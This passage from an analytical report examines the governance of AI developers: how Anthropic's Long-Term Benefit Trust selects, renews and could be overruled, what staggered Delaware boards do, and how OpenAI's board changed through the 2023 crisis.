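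The trust's lack of technical AI safety expertise since Christiano left may be an example, because trustees without that background may find it harder to judge candidates who have it. A more innocent explanation is that many of the best AI safety researchers work for Anthropic or its rivals, so they have conflicts of interest.

American charities offer broader evidence, since many of their boards choose their own members. *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) reports an Urban Institute survey of more than 5,000 charities. On average, 86% of board members were white, and about half the boards had only white members. Boards that considered it important for recruits to be friends or acquaintances of sitting members also tended to be less active in their duties. This is only a correlation, and a weak board may turn to its friends because nobody else will join. Ethnicity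 is also a poor guide to whether someone will challenge a chief executive. Still, the survey suggests that boards recruit largely from circles their members already know, and that this doesn't make them more vigilant.

Self-selection would be less risky if outsiders could correct a series of bad choices. Shareholders can vote out a complacent board of directors, but trustees decide for themselves whether to keep a complacent colleague, and they may be just as complacent.

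### How yearly renewal affects dissent

In the model, members leave at random. But with one-year terms, the majority can also decline to reappoint sceptics, and outsiders might never learn of the disagreement.

The possibility of not being renewed can affect trustees even if it never happens. Suppose a trustee normally has a 90% chance of renewal each year, but opposing the majority on a serious matter cuts the next chance to 60%. Opposing the majority then reduces the trustee's expected future service from nine years to six. A trustee who joined mainly for prestige might stay quiet to keep the seat, and one who joined out of concern about AI might do the same to be there for a more important vote.

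The pressure is greater on a small body. When the trust had only three members, any two could have ended the third's service. But trustees don't depend on the trust for their living. Bernanke would lose much less by leaving it than a full-time judge would by losing their job.

Courts have more experience with this problem. In *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued that an international court can fully achieve at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. Independence means that judges decide on the facts and the law. Accountability in these courts comes mainly from judges having to seek reappointment, and transparency means disclosing how each judge voted. A judge has a reason to please a government that can see the judge's votes and decides whether the judge gets another term.

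Dunoff and Pollack drew on interviews with current and former judges and compared how several courts dealt with the trade-off. Judges of the European Union's Court of Justice serve renewable six-year terms, but the court publishes no dissents, so governments can't tell who voted against them. The European Court of Human Rights publishes individual opinions. From 1998, its judges served renewable six-year terms and needed their own government to renominate them. In 2010 the member states changed this to a single nine-year term, giving up some accountability for more independence.

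In *The Impartiality of International Judges*, Erik Voeten (2008) studied dissents at the court before the change and found some sign that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was a party to the case. But the judges' own views about human rights explained more of their behaviour, and he found them fairly impartial overall. Renewal therefore seems to put some pressure on members, though it is probably not the main influence on how they vote.

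Secret deliberations protect judges at the Court of Justice because the governments that control their reappointment are not present. Secrecy would not protect the trust's trustees in the same way, because the colleagues who decide whether to reappoint a trustee know what that trustee argued. Confidential meetings can still protect trustees from the company and its investors.

A single long term would remove that pressure, but it would make a poor choice harder to undo. If trustees with nine-year terms realised after a year that a new colleague never read the papers, that colleague would stay for eight more years unless they could prove grounds for removal. Non-renewable terms also mean that members may need another job afterwards. A judge appointed at 45 will need one at 54, and the home government may be a likely employer.

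The trust could keep its yearly reviews and still protect dissenters by making it harder to refuse renewal. Suppose a trustee stays unless all four colleagues vote against renewal. In the three-against-two example, each sceptic would then be safe as long as the other supported them, while a trustee who had stopped attending meetings would probably have no supporters. A lone dissenter could still be removed, but it would help if the trustees had to give written reasons for a refusal and publish them unless the departing member objected.

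### What "in consultation with Anthropic" could allow

The trustees' duty to consult gives the company some influence over elections it doesn't control. As Morley and colleagues described it, trustees must consider the company's views but don't have to follow them. In practice, consultation could range from a courtesy call after the trustees have made up their minds to the chief executive suggesting most of the names.

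Even a right to object to candidates can change the trust considerably if the trustees usually give way. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of all suitable candidates would stand up to Anthropic when it mattered. The company objects to 60% of those candidates and to 10% of the others, and the trustees drop anyone it objects to. Only 31% of the remaining candidates would stand up to the company. If the trustees chose five of them at random, the chance of getting at least three who would do so would be 17%, compared with 50% without the objections. The company could therefore make the trust much less likely to oppose it without having a veto or objecting to every difficult candidate.

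Research on companies suggests that this kind of influence can make boards less independent. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack (1999) found that large American companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee. Investors also reacted less favourably when these companies appointed independent directors. Companies with powerful chief executives may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the chief executive's involvement caused these differences.

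Formal independence may not be enough either. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of a company's directors who had joined after its chief executive took office. Boards with a larger share of these directors were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance. They also paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to results. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive seemed to be effective monitors, while those who had joined afterwards behaved as if they weren't independent.

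Every trustee joined the trust while Dario Amodei was chief executive, so by this measure the trust is completely co-opted. This overstates his likely influence, because trustees elect each other and a chief executive usually has more influence over who joins a company board. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's description of the trustees as independent of management and investors. The trustees hold no shares, which rules out one conflict of interest but doesn't show how they became candidates.

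The consultation also includes directors whom the trust itself elects and can remove, so they have a reason to prefer undemanding trustees.

The timing of the company's input would make a large difference. If the trustees agree on a shortlist before they speak to the company, its leaders can still warn them about anything they missed, such as a candidate's undisclosed business with a rival. But if the company comments on the first list of names, it can remove people before most trustees have met them. The trustees could also record every objection and what they did about it. Over ten elections, this record would show whether they had ever chosen someone the company opposed.

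### The prospect of a job at the company

Self-selection doesn't stop a company from rewarding its overseers later. A trustee can't own shares in Anthropic, but a former trustee can take a well-paid job there, and senior jobs at technology companies usually come with shares. Cuéllar moved from the trust to Anthropic's management in August 2026. There is no public evidence that the prospect of the job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. But the remaining trustees now know that the company hires from the trust, and the hope of a job can influence a trustee even if the company never offers one.

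Studies of other overseers have reached different conclusions. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, examined credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those from other agencies, but did not inflate their ratings of other companies. By contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had mostly been tougher in their cases, perhaps because winning showed how good they were.

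A trustee's position is more like the analyst's. A lawyer can impress many future employers by being tough on one company, but a trustee who wants to work for Anthropic has to impress the company they oversee. Anthropic might well respect a rigorous trustee, but it seems less likely to hire one who had tried to replace its chief executive.

A waiting period would make such a job less tempting. If trustees had to wait a year before working for Anthropic, Cuéllar could not have started before August 2027, and the company might have hired somebody else. American law similarly bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. For the trust, the simplest version would be a promise by Anthropic not to hire former trustees for a fixed time, since the trustees could easily see whether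 Anthropic had kept it.

The rule would lead some qualified people to turn down a seat on the trust, because those who understand AI well enough to oversee a developer are often people who might want to work for one. A one-year wait is also a lot to ask of someone who serves for only a year. And the rule wouldn't stop an executive from hinting that a job would be available after the wait.

A rule limited to Anthropic would not cover its competitors either. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. He had left the trust more than two years earlier, so even a two-year ban covering every AI developer would not have prevented the move. Allowing such a move seems reasonable, since the ban's purpose is to protect decisions trustees make in office, and few people plan their votes around a job several years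 away.

A waiting period works best alongside a duty to disclose job talks at once and to withdraw from any business the talks might affect. The duty to withdraw applies during the weeks when a trustee has an offer to consider, while the waiting period also covers the months before, when the trustee is only hoping for one. Withdrawal is harder to manage when a trust has vacant seats. If one of the three trustees had withdrawn in the spring of 2026, the other two would have had to do work meant for five.

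### Can stockholders overrule the trust?

From the start, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, called this a "failsafe" and explained that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such things right on the first attempt. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power over the board, but the announcement gave no percentages.

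In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this omission could defeat the trust's purpose. If stockholders could abolish the trust whenever it displeased them, its power to elect directors would be of little use in the conflicts it was created for. Stockholders might never need to vote, because trustees who knew about the threat would avoid provoking them. The post also raised concerns about a clause that lets the company and some long-term stockholders "enforce" the trust, and suggested that Anthropic had kept the trust agreement private because the details would look bad.

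The argument showed that the public had no good reason to believe in the trust's power, but it didn't show that the trust was powerless. The post also didn't claim that giving the trustees more power would necessarily be better. Somebody might have to intervene if the trust collapsed or abused its position.

Some answers came when the same writer obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. As *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* reported, stockholders could approve changes to the trust's rights in the charter in two ways:

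- 85% of the general voting power could agree, not counting the trust's own shares.
- Three groups could agree separately: 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the Series A shares (from an early funding round) and 75% of the other preferred shares with votes.

These thresholds are demanding. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that such changes also needed the approval of 75% of the company's directors. On a board of five, that meant four, so once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to agree. The worry about enforcement also became less serious after an independent person told the writer that this was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. The writer had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious.

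But stockholders blocked by the charter might still be able to change the trust agreement. In October 2026, loops examined a newer charter, found no way to override the trust without its consent, and concluded that any such power must be in the agreement. Four months earlier, Fortune (2026) had described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it.

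The trust has also used its main power by electing directors from 2024 onwards. This shows that it is allowed to act, contrary to the suspicion that it never would be. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a dispute, because none of those elections is known to have gone against the company's wishes.

### What the share sale changed

Anthropic (2026) completed its first sale of shares to the public on 20 November 2026, which changed the distribution of votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explained the classes of stock in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote. Holders of Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, divide the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires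 them. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

Outside investors can therefore no longer overrule the trust by themselves, because any majority of the general vote, and so any supermajority, needs the founders' votes. The founders can't reach a supermajority alone either. If the old 85% threshold still applied, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The current charter and trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its S-1, set the figures that now apply. The old formula was based on preferred shares, and it very likely changed because the company's stock is now divided into five classes of common shares.

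The founders would not have this veto in two situations. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A holders, so 85% support among those holders would produce 85% of the total. The share also disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

The sale also gave employees a role. Anthropic created Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on a few limited matters and no economic rights. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the news site TechCrunch, described one way this could happen. One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging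 misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees.

The trust seems able to fill three of its seats as it likes, but it may need the employees' support to fill the fourth, and it has no majority without that seat. If the designated director sided with the three directors elected by the other stockholders, those four could outvote the trust's other three appointees. The trustees could then try to replace that director, and the committee could send the matter to the employees.

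Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder, here the trust, controls the election of most of the board. The trust's power over the board has therefore allowed an executive to join the committee that can challenge the trust's choice of director. Shivdasani and Yermack linked a similar arrangement to less independent boards.

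It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they may know more about its risks than the trustees do. But they may also own shares and feel loyal to their leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, an employee revolt helped bring him back within days.

The 2024 argument was mainly about investors. The new structure protects the trust from them fairly well, but less well from the company's own leaders. The founders have more reason than most stockholders to care about the mission, and each has promised to give away 80% of their stake. But Lichtenberg put each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. They also run the company that the trust is meant to check, so an override that depends on them is least likely to be used when they and the trustees have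 become too comfortable with each other.

An override is also a crude remedy for a poor choice of trustee, because stockholders would have to rewrite or end the trust to deal with one person. The company and long-term stockholders can go to court if the trustees break the trust's rules, but a trustee may be complacent or show poor judgement without breaking any. Under the arrangements Anthropic has described, only the other trustees can quietly replace a colleague who isn't very good at the job.

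## Do staggered company boards protect a mission or protect incumbents?

Anthropic plans to stagger the terms of its company directors, but only after most of its founders have left. Staggered terms slow down anyone who wants to replace the directors, so investors and managers have fought over them since the takeover battles of the 1980s. Researchers have therefore studied staggered terms more closely in companies than anywhere else, but mostly to find out whether shareholders gained or lost money.

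### Why replacing a majority takes two elections

Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(d) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a company stagger its board by dividing the directors into as many as three groups, whose terms end at successive annual meetings.

On a staggered board of nine, three seats come up for election each year, so a buyer must win at two annual meetings to gain a majority. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) points out that a Delaware company can leave thirteen months between annual meetings. A buyer who begins a campaign just after one meeting could therefore wait more than two years for a majority.

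Staggered terms would do little to protect directors if shareholders could dismiss them between elections. On an ordinary Delaware board, holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director for any reason. On a classified (staggered) board, Section 141(k) lets shareholders remove a director only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without it. Cause means something like fraud or serious neglect, not a disagreement about strategy.

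Companies can't easily protect directors from removal without cause unless they stagger the board. VAALCO Energy, an oil company, tried to do so while its whole board stood for election every year, and a Delaware court struck the rule down in 2015. According to RLF's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016), a company can bar removal without cause only if it has a staggered board or cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate.

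But staggered terms don't protect a board if the company's charter allows removal at will. The terms still spread ordinary departures over three years, while a majority can remove the whole board at any time.

Staggered terms are most powerful when combined with a *poison pill*, a plan that lets every shareholder except a hostile buyer purchase new shares at a discount once the buyer's stake passes a set level. The new shares would make the takeover prohibitively expensive, and only the directors can cancel the plan. A buyer who can't persuade them has to replace most of them first.

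### The fight for Airgas

In February 2010 Air Products, an American maker of industrial gases, offered $60 a share for its smaller rival Airgas, whose shares had closed at $43.53. Airgas had nine directors in three groups and a poison pill that would take effect if a buyer acquired 15% of its shares. The directors rejected the offer.

Air Products put up three candidates at the Airgas annual meeting that September, and all three won. Shareholders also approved its proposal to hold the next meeting in January 2011, four months later, which would have let Air Products compete for another three seats. A Delaware judge allowed the early meeting in October. In November the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision, because the change would have cut eight months from the terms of sitting directors. The court treated this as a way of removing them, which required 67% of the votes under Airgas's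 charter.

The three newcomers asked for fresh financial advice, and in December they joined the rest of the board in rejecting a final offer of $70, which Air Products had presumably not expected. The directors unanimously valued Airgas at $78 or more.

In February 2011 Chancellor William Chandler ruled that the board could keep its poison pill, and Air Products dropped its bid the same day. Chandler thought shareholders already had all the information they needed to decide for themselves, but he considered himself bound by earlier Delaware decisions. He also accepted that the board had some reason for concern, because traders who had bought shares in the hope of a quick sale owned a large part of the company and might have taken $70 a share even if patient owners would have done better to wait.

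Airgas agreed in 2015 to sell itself to the French company Air Liquide for $143 a share, 104% more than Air Products' last offer. The sale closed in May 2016. The S&P 500 rose by about 54%, excluding dividends, between the ruling and the closing, so the shareholders who waited did well even in a strong market.

Defenders of staggered boards like the Airgas story, in which the directors were right about a price. But it is only one company, and cases where directors refuse a good offer and the company then declines tend not to become famous. Airgas's directors also used their power to get more money for shareholders, so their success is weak evidence of how a board would treat a mission that costs money.

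### Long-term plans, safe jobs and continuity

Directors who can't lose control in a single election can approve a research programme that will depress profits for five years. They can also make promises to employees and customers that a new owner might break. If the share price is temporarily low, they can hold out until it recovers or a better offer arrives. On this view, shareholders benefit from limiting their own power, because other people are more willing to invest in a relationship with a company that won't suddenly change direction.

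The opposing argument is that the same security protects managers who are lazy, overpaid or wrong. Most shareholders hold too little stock to supervise a company closely, so they rely partly on the threat that someone will buy the company and dismiss its managers. Staggered terms weaken that threat, and the managers with the most to fear from a takeover have the strongest reason to want them.

Ordinary turnover hardly ever removes a majority of a company's directors at once, even when they all face election every year. This weakens another argument companies make for staggered terms, that they provide continuity. About 9% of independent directors in the S&P 500 leave each year, and nearly all those boards hold yearly elections. If nine directors each had an independent 9% chance of leaving, five or more would leave in the same year about once in 1,800 years. Real departures are less independent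 than that, so losing a majority is probably more common than this estimate, but still rare.

Staggered terms therefore add continuity mainly when shareholders want to replace more directors than are up for election that year. Those are also the cases in which staggered terms entrench incumbents. Someone who values the continuity has to believe that the sitting directors are usually right in such disputes, or at least that shareholders should have to consider the change for a second year.

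Airgas does illustrate one benefit of a staggered board. Three directors joined with the backing of the bidder, Air Products, and changed their minds after meeting colleagues who knew the company well. If Air Products had replaced all nine directors in September, no incumbents would have remained to challenge the newcomers' views.

### What happens to bids and share values

In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian examined 92 hostile bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000. They separated out "effective" staggered boards, which a bidder couldn't get around by enlarging the board or removing directors without cause. Their estimates for an average target follow.

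| What happened to the target | Without an effective staggered board | With one |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| The first bidder bought it | 34% | 14% |
| Another company bought it | 32% | 25% |

No bidder in those five years won control of an effective staggered board through elections. For shareholders, staying independent didn't make up for the missed chances to sell the company. Over the nine months after a bid, shareholders in targets with these boards earned about 8 to 10% less than shareholders in other targets.

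That study began with companies that had already received a hostile bid. *Board Classification and Managerial Entrenchment* (Thomas Bates, David Becher and Michael Lemmon, 2008) covered a broader set of takeovers, including friendly ones, and found that a classified board didn't change the chance that a target would eventually be sold. Companies with classified boards were slightly less likely to receive a bid, and their shareholders kept a larger share of the gains when a deal went through. Perhaps staggered boards mostly stop the bids that directors oppose, which are a small part of the total.

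Most researchers measure value outside takeovers with Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its assets. In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2005) compared American companies between 1995 and 2002. After adjusting for other differences, they found that companies with staggered boards had a lower Q, by an amount they considered economically meaningful. The gap was larger where the charter required staggering than where the bylaws did. One would expect this if entrenchment caused the gap, because shareholders can usually change bylaws by themselves, while a charter amendment needs the directors' support.

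In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe instead followed companies over time, using data from 1978 to 2015 to see how a company's Q changed when it adopted or dropped staggered terms. They found no sign that staggering lowered Q. Value rose with staggering among companies that did a lot of research or depended heavily on relationships with employees, customers and suppliers.

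*How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Cohen and Charles Wang, 2013) used the Airgas rulings as a kind of experiment. If the October decision had stood, shareholders at other staggered Delaware companies could have called early meetings too. A company that had met in November 2010 might have faced another election two months later, while one that had met in January was almost due for its next meeting anyway. The shares of companies whose next meeting was further off rose relative to the others after the October ruling and fell after the November reversal. Investors apparently thought weaker staggered boards would make these companies more valuable.

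Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov (2017) replied in *Do Staggered Boards Harm Shareholders?* that the result was no longer statistically significant once they left out a few very small companies. Cohen and Wang answered the same year that the result held up in a wide range of further tests. Whichever side is right, a finding that depends this much on which small stocks are included is hard to rely on.

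The evidence most favourable to staggered boards comes from a Massachusetts law. In 1990 the British company BTR tried to buy Norton, a Worcester manufacturer, and the state responded by imposing staggered boards on companies incorporated there. (Within weeks, Norton agreed to a higher offer from the French company Saint-Gobain.) Because the state imposed the change, the results are less likely to reflect differences between companies that want staggered boards and companies that don't. Robert Daines, Shelley Li and Wang (2021) found in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* that the affected companies' Q, profits, investment and patents all increased, mainly at innovative companies. But the evidence covers only one state, and something else may have affected Massachusetts companies in the 1990s, when technology firms did well.

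### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which companies choose staggered terms. If struggling companies adopt them to deter bidders attracted by a low share price, a comparison across companies will make staggered terms look harmful even if they have no effect. Following the same company over time avoids this problem but can also mislead, since a board may change its terms just when the company's prospects are changing for other reasons.

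Tobin's Q also reflects both how well a company is run and the chance that someone will buy it at a premium. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if the company stayed independent, and there is a 10% chance of a buyout at $140. Investors should pay $104. If a staggered board halves the chance of a sale, the price falls to $102, even though the company is run no worse than before. A 2% drop could therefore reflect the lower chance of a sale rather than bad management.

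In *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2018), Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied nearly 3,000 companies using data from 1990 to 2013. They found that earlier positive and negative results both lost significance when they accounted for other company features. They concluded that staggering helps some companies and hurts others, with no significant effect on average.

More recent work suggests that a company's age is one of the differences. In *The Life Cycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses*, William Johnson, Jonathan Karpoff and Sangho Yi (2022) studied staggered boards together with other defences and found that companies with more defences were worth more when young and less as they grew older. Companies seldom drop their defences, so one that once protected a promising research programme can later protect an ageing management. This fits the Massachusetts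 results and could explain why results differed between samples with different mixes of companies.

A staggered board probably has a small average effect on share value, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the company. An AI developer that spends heavily on research resembles the companies that seem to benefit. However, Anthropic has scheduled its staggered board for later in the company's life, when such defences appear to cost shareholders the most.

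### A reason to refuse

Even a perfect estimate of how staggered terms affect share value wouldn't show whether they protect a mission. Directors might lower the company's Tobin's Q by delaying a profitable model because it was dangerous, which is what the public would want, or raise it by abandoning safety work.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argued that refusing Musk's offer would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum, because he had offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. That may overstate the law, since Delaware doesn't generally require directors to sell whenever a bid is high. Even so, Twitter had a staggered board and adopted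 a poison pill the day after Musk made his offer, but agreed to sell ten days later.

Airgas's directors could refuse a takeover bid because they believed the price was too low, but Twitter's directors would have needed a different reason. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That gives them legal grounds to turn down a high price from a reckless buyer, and staggered terms would give them time to do so.

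A staggered board doesn't protect a company's purpose if the directors lose interest in it. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 with a staggered board and a certification for its social and environmental standards. By 2017 its share price had fallen and an activist investor was demanding changes. The existing directors kept control of the board, but they replaced the chief executive, cut jobs and let the certification go. Their three-year terms protected the directors but not the standards, though the directors may have been right to make these changes, and Etsy's business recovered strongly.

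### When Anthropic's board will change

For now, Anthropic relies on the founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, instead of staggered terms. Those votes don't depend on how much of the company the founders own. Based on the share counts Lichtenberg reported, the seven founders together hold roughly 10% of Anthropic. If they gave away the 80% they have pledged, they would have about 2% left and the same voting power.

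People who worry about entrenchment would find this alarming, because managers with full control and a small stake lose little money when they make mistakes. Anthropic would reply that a small stake also gives leaders less reason to choose profit over safety. Either way, no hostile buyer can win a board election while the founders vote together.

According to the Reuters report that KSL carried, the board will become staggered once the Class F share no longer exists, with directors divided into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. The share lasts as long as at least three of the seven founders remain, so five have to leave first. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of an earlier Reuters report on a draft of the filing, lists quitting, dying, selling too many shares, and removal for cause as ways a founder can lose their place.

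The voting group includes only seven founders. Dina (2026) noted in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing leaves out Mann, although Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

The change could be a long way off. All seven founders have stayed since the company began. If each left independently at a rate of 5% a year, it would take 22 years on average for five to leave, and at 10% it would take 11. The draft counted founders' successors towards the minimum of three. If departing founders can pass on their places, the special share could remain after all seven have left, and the board might never split.

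### What staggering would add to the trust

Once the Class F share is gone, a buyer with a majority of the ordinary voting shares could elect three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust would still elect the other four. As long as the trust survives and does its job, nobody can take over the board by buying shares, whether or not directors' terms are staggered.

Staggering becomes important if the trust's power disappears. KSL notes that Anthropic's filing also provides for a future without the trust's special stock. Shareholders would then presumably elect all seven directors, in groups of two, two and three, so a hostile buyer would need two annual meetings to win four seats. The delay would give regulators, employees and other shareholders a year or more to object. It wouldn't stop a buyer willing to wait, and a company developing powerful AI might attract one.

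The split could also change the trust's relationship with its own directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as generally able to elect and remove them. Under section 141(k), when one class of stock elects certain directors, the holders of that class also decide whether to remove them without cause. The trust is the only holder of its class of stock, so on an unclassified board it can by default remove its directors without cause at any time, except for the designated seat, which has a special procedure.

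By default, stockholders can remove directors on a classified board only for cause, and this rule would bind the trust like any other stockholder unless the charter overrode it. Section 141(d) also lets a charter give separately elected directors their own terms, so Anthropic could exempt the trust's four directors from the three-year rotation. A classified board's effect on the trust therefore depends more on the charter's wording than on the three-year term.

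Suppose the charter left the default in place and spread the trust's four directors across all three groups. If the trustees decided that one director had become too close to management, they might have to wait up to three years for that director's term to end. Replacing all four would take three annual meetings. If the trustees could remove directors at will, they could do either without waiting for terms to end.

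If trustees' terms are still one year long, each trustee would face renewal three times during a single director's term. At the rate trustees left between 2023 and 2026, only about a quarter of those who had elected a director would still be on the trust when that director's term ended. Directors would usually remember more of the company's past than the trustees supposed to supervise them, and a director who had stopped listening to the trust could wait for its members to change.

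The slow board might be useful, though, if a majority of trustees stopped caring about safety and used the yearly renewals to push out the others. That majority could replace all four directors immediately if they were removable at will, but would have to wait until the third annual meeting if they were removable only for cause.

A rule that makes it easy for a good trust to dismiss directors also makes it easy for a bad one. A compromise would allow the trust to remove directors at any time, but only with the votes of four trustees. A bare majority of three couldn't clear out the board, but four trustees could still remove a failing director without proving misconduct. The trust would have to keep its seats filled, because with only three members, as it had for most of its first three years, it could not have removed anyone.

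## How do other bodies that oversee AI developers handle terms and turnover?

The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI is the body most similar to Anthropic's trust. Its directors choose one another and control the company, and they initially served one-year terms. In November 2023, five of the six directors lost their seats within a week, none because a term had ended. Meta, Google, the European Union and the United States have created other bodies with some part in overseeing AI developers. Their lifespans range from nine days to more than a century.

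### OpenAI's original rules

The bylaws OpenAI had to file when it registered as a charity in California allowed for one to seven directors, who were also the corporation's only voting members (*Initial Registration Form*, 2017). The members elected the directors every year, so in practice the directors elected themselves. A director stayed in office until a successor took the seat, and someone who filled a vacancy served only the rest of the predecessor's term. The members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause.

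Apart from the holdover rule, this closely resembles what Anthropic announced for its trust six years later. But the yearly election was almost redundant, because a majority of directors could remove a colleague at will without waiting for it.

The form listed three directors: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Christopher Clark. By the start of 2023 the board had nine, more than the original maximum, so OpenAI must have amended at least that limit.

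Some departing directors seem to have privately chosen their successors. In late 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left OpenAI's board, and Helen Toner, who had worked there, joined it. Loeber inferred in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Karnofsky had picked Toner to take the seat. If so, the directors' vote only confirmed his choice.

### Three empty seats

Three directors left OpenAI's board in the first seven months of 2023: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who ran for president that year. Hoffman said he left to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since he had co-founded a competing AI company. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reported that Altman, the chief executive, had insisted that he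 leave.

The board did not fill any of the three seats. According to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, some directors clashed with Altman over who should get them. The six remaining directors were three founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three independent directors (Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley), so the board could not have elected anyone if it split evenly.

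The vacancies also made each remaining member's vote count for more. In October, Altman tried to have Toner removed after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying a product. If he had succeeded, the three founders would have outnumbered the two remaining independents. Voting together, they could have filled four empty seats and controlled the board for years.

Sutskever joined the three independent directors, and on 16 November the four voted to dismiss Altman. Four votes were a majority because the board had only six members. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed or been replaced, the board would have had nine members, and the four would have needed at least one more vote. Leaving seats unfilled for eight months had unintentionally made it easier to dismiss the chief executive.

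### Five days in November 2023

The directors told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave hardly any details. OpenAI's executives demanded that the board resign. By 20 November more than 700 of the company's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned.

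If the original removal rule still applied, only the directors could remove a director. They could legally have refused to leave, and longer terms would not have made their seats any safer. But if almost every employee had left, the board would have had little to oversee. When an executive objected that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, Toner answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Her colleagues were apparently less willing to risk that outcome, and they negotiated.

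Under the deal reached late on 21 November, Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Brockman, who had quit in protest, did not rejoin it. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reported that the outgoing directors pushed to keep D'Angelo on the board, partly because they wanted someone there who would remember the dispute and what led to it. No rule required any overlap between the old and new boards, so they had to negotiate for it while also negotiating over the new directors and an investigation.

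The table shows how much of the board from the start of 2023 remained at each stage.

| Date | Directors | Directors who had also served at the start of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 9 |
| Early November 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| End of November 2023 | 3 | 1 (D'Angelo) |
| June 2026 | 8 | 2 (D'Angelo and Altman) |
| September 2026 | 11 | 2 (D'Angelo and Altman) |

The investigation was meant to establish what had happened, and it could have restored some of the institutional knowledge the board had lost. It ended in March 2024, when OpenAI published a short summary, Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors were appointed. One of them, Fidji Simo, joined OpenAI's management the following year. Cuéllar later made a similar move from the trust to Anthropic.

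The only two directors who remember the board before the crisis, D'Angelo and Altman, the chief executive, took opposite sides in it. This is better than having only Altman's account, but if D'Angelo left, Altman would be the only director with first-hand knowledge of why the board dismissed him.

### The rules since OpenAI's restructuring

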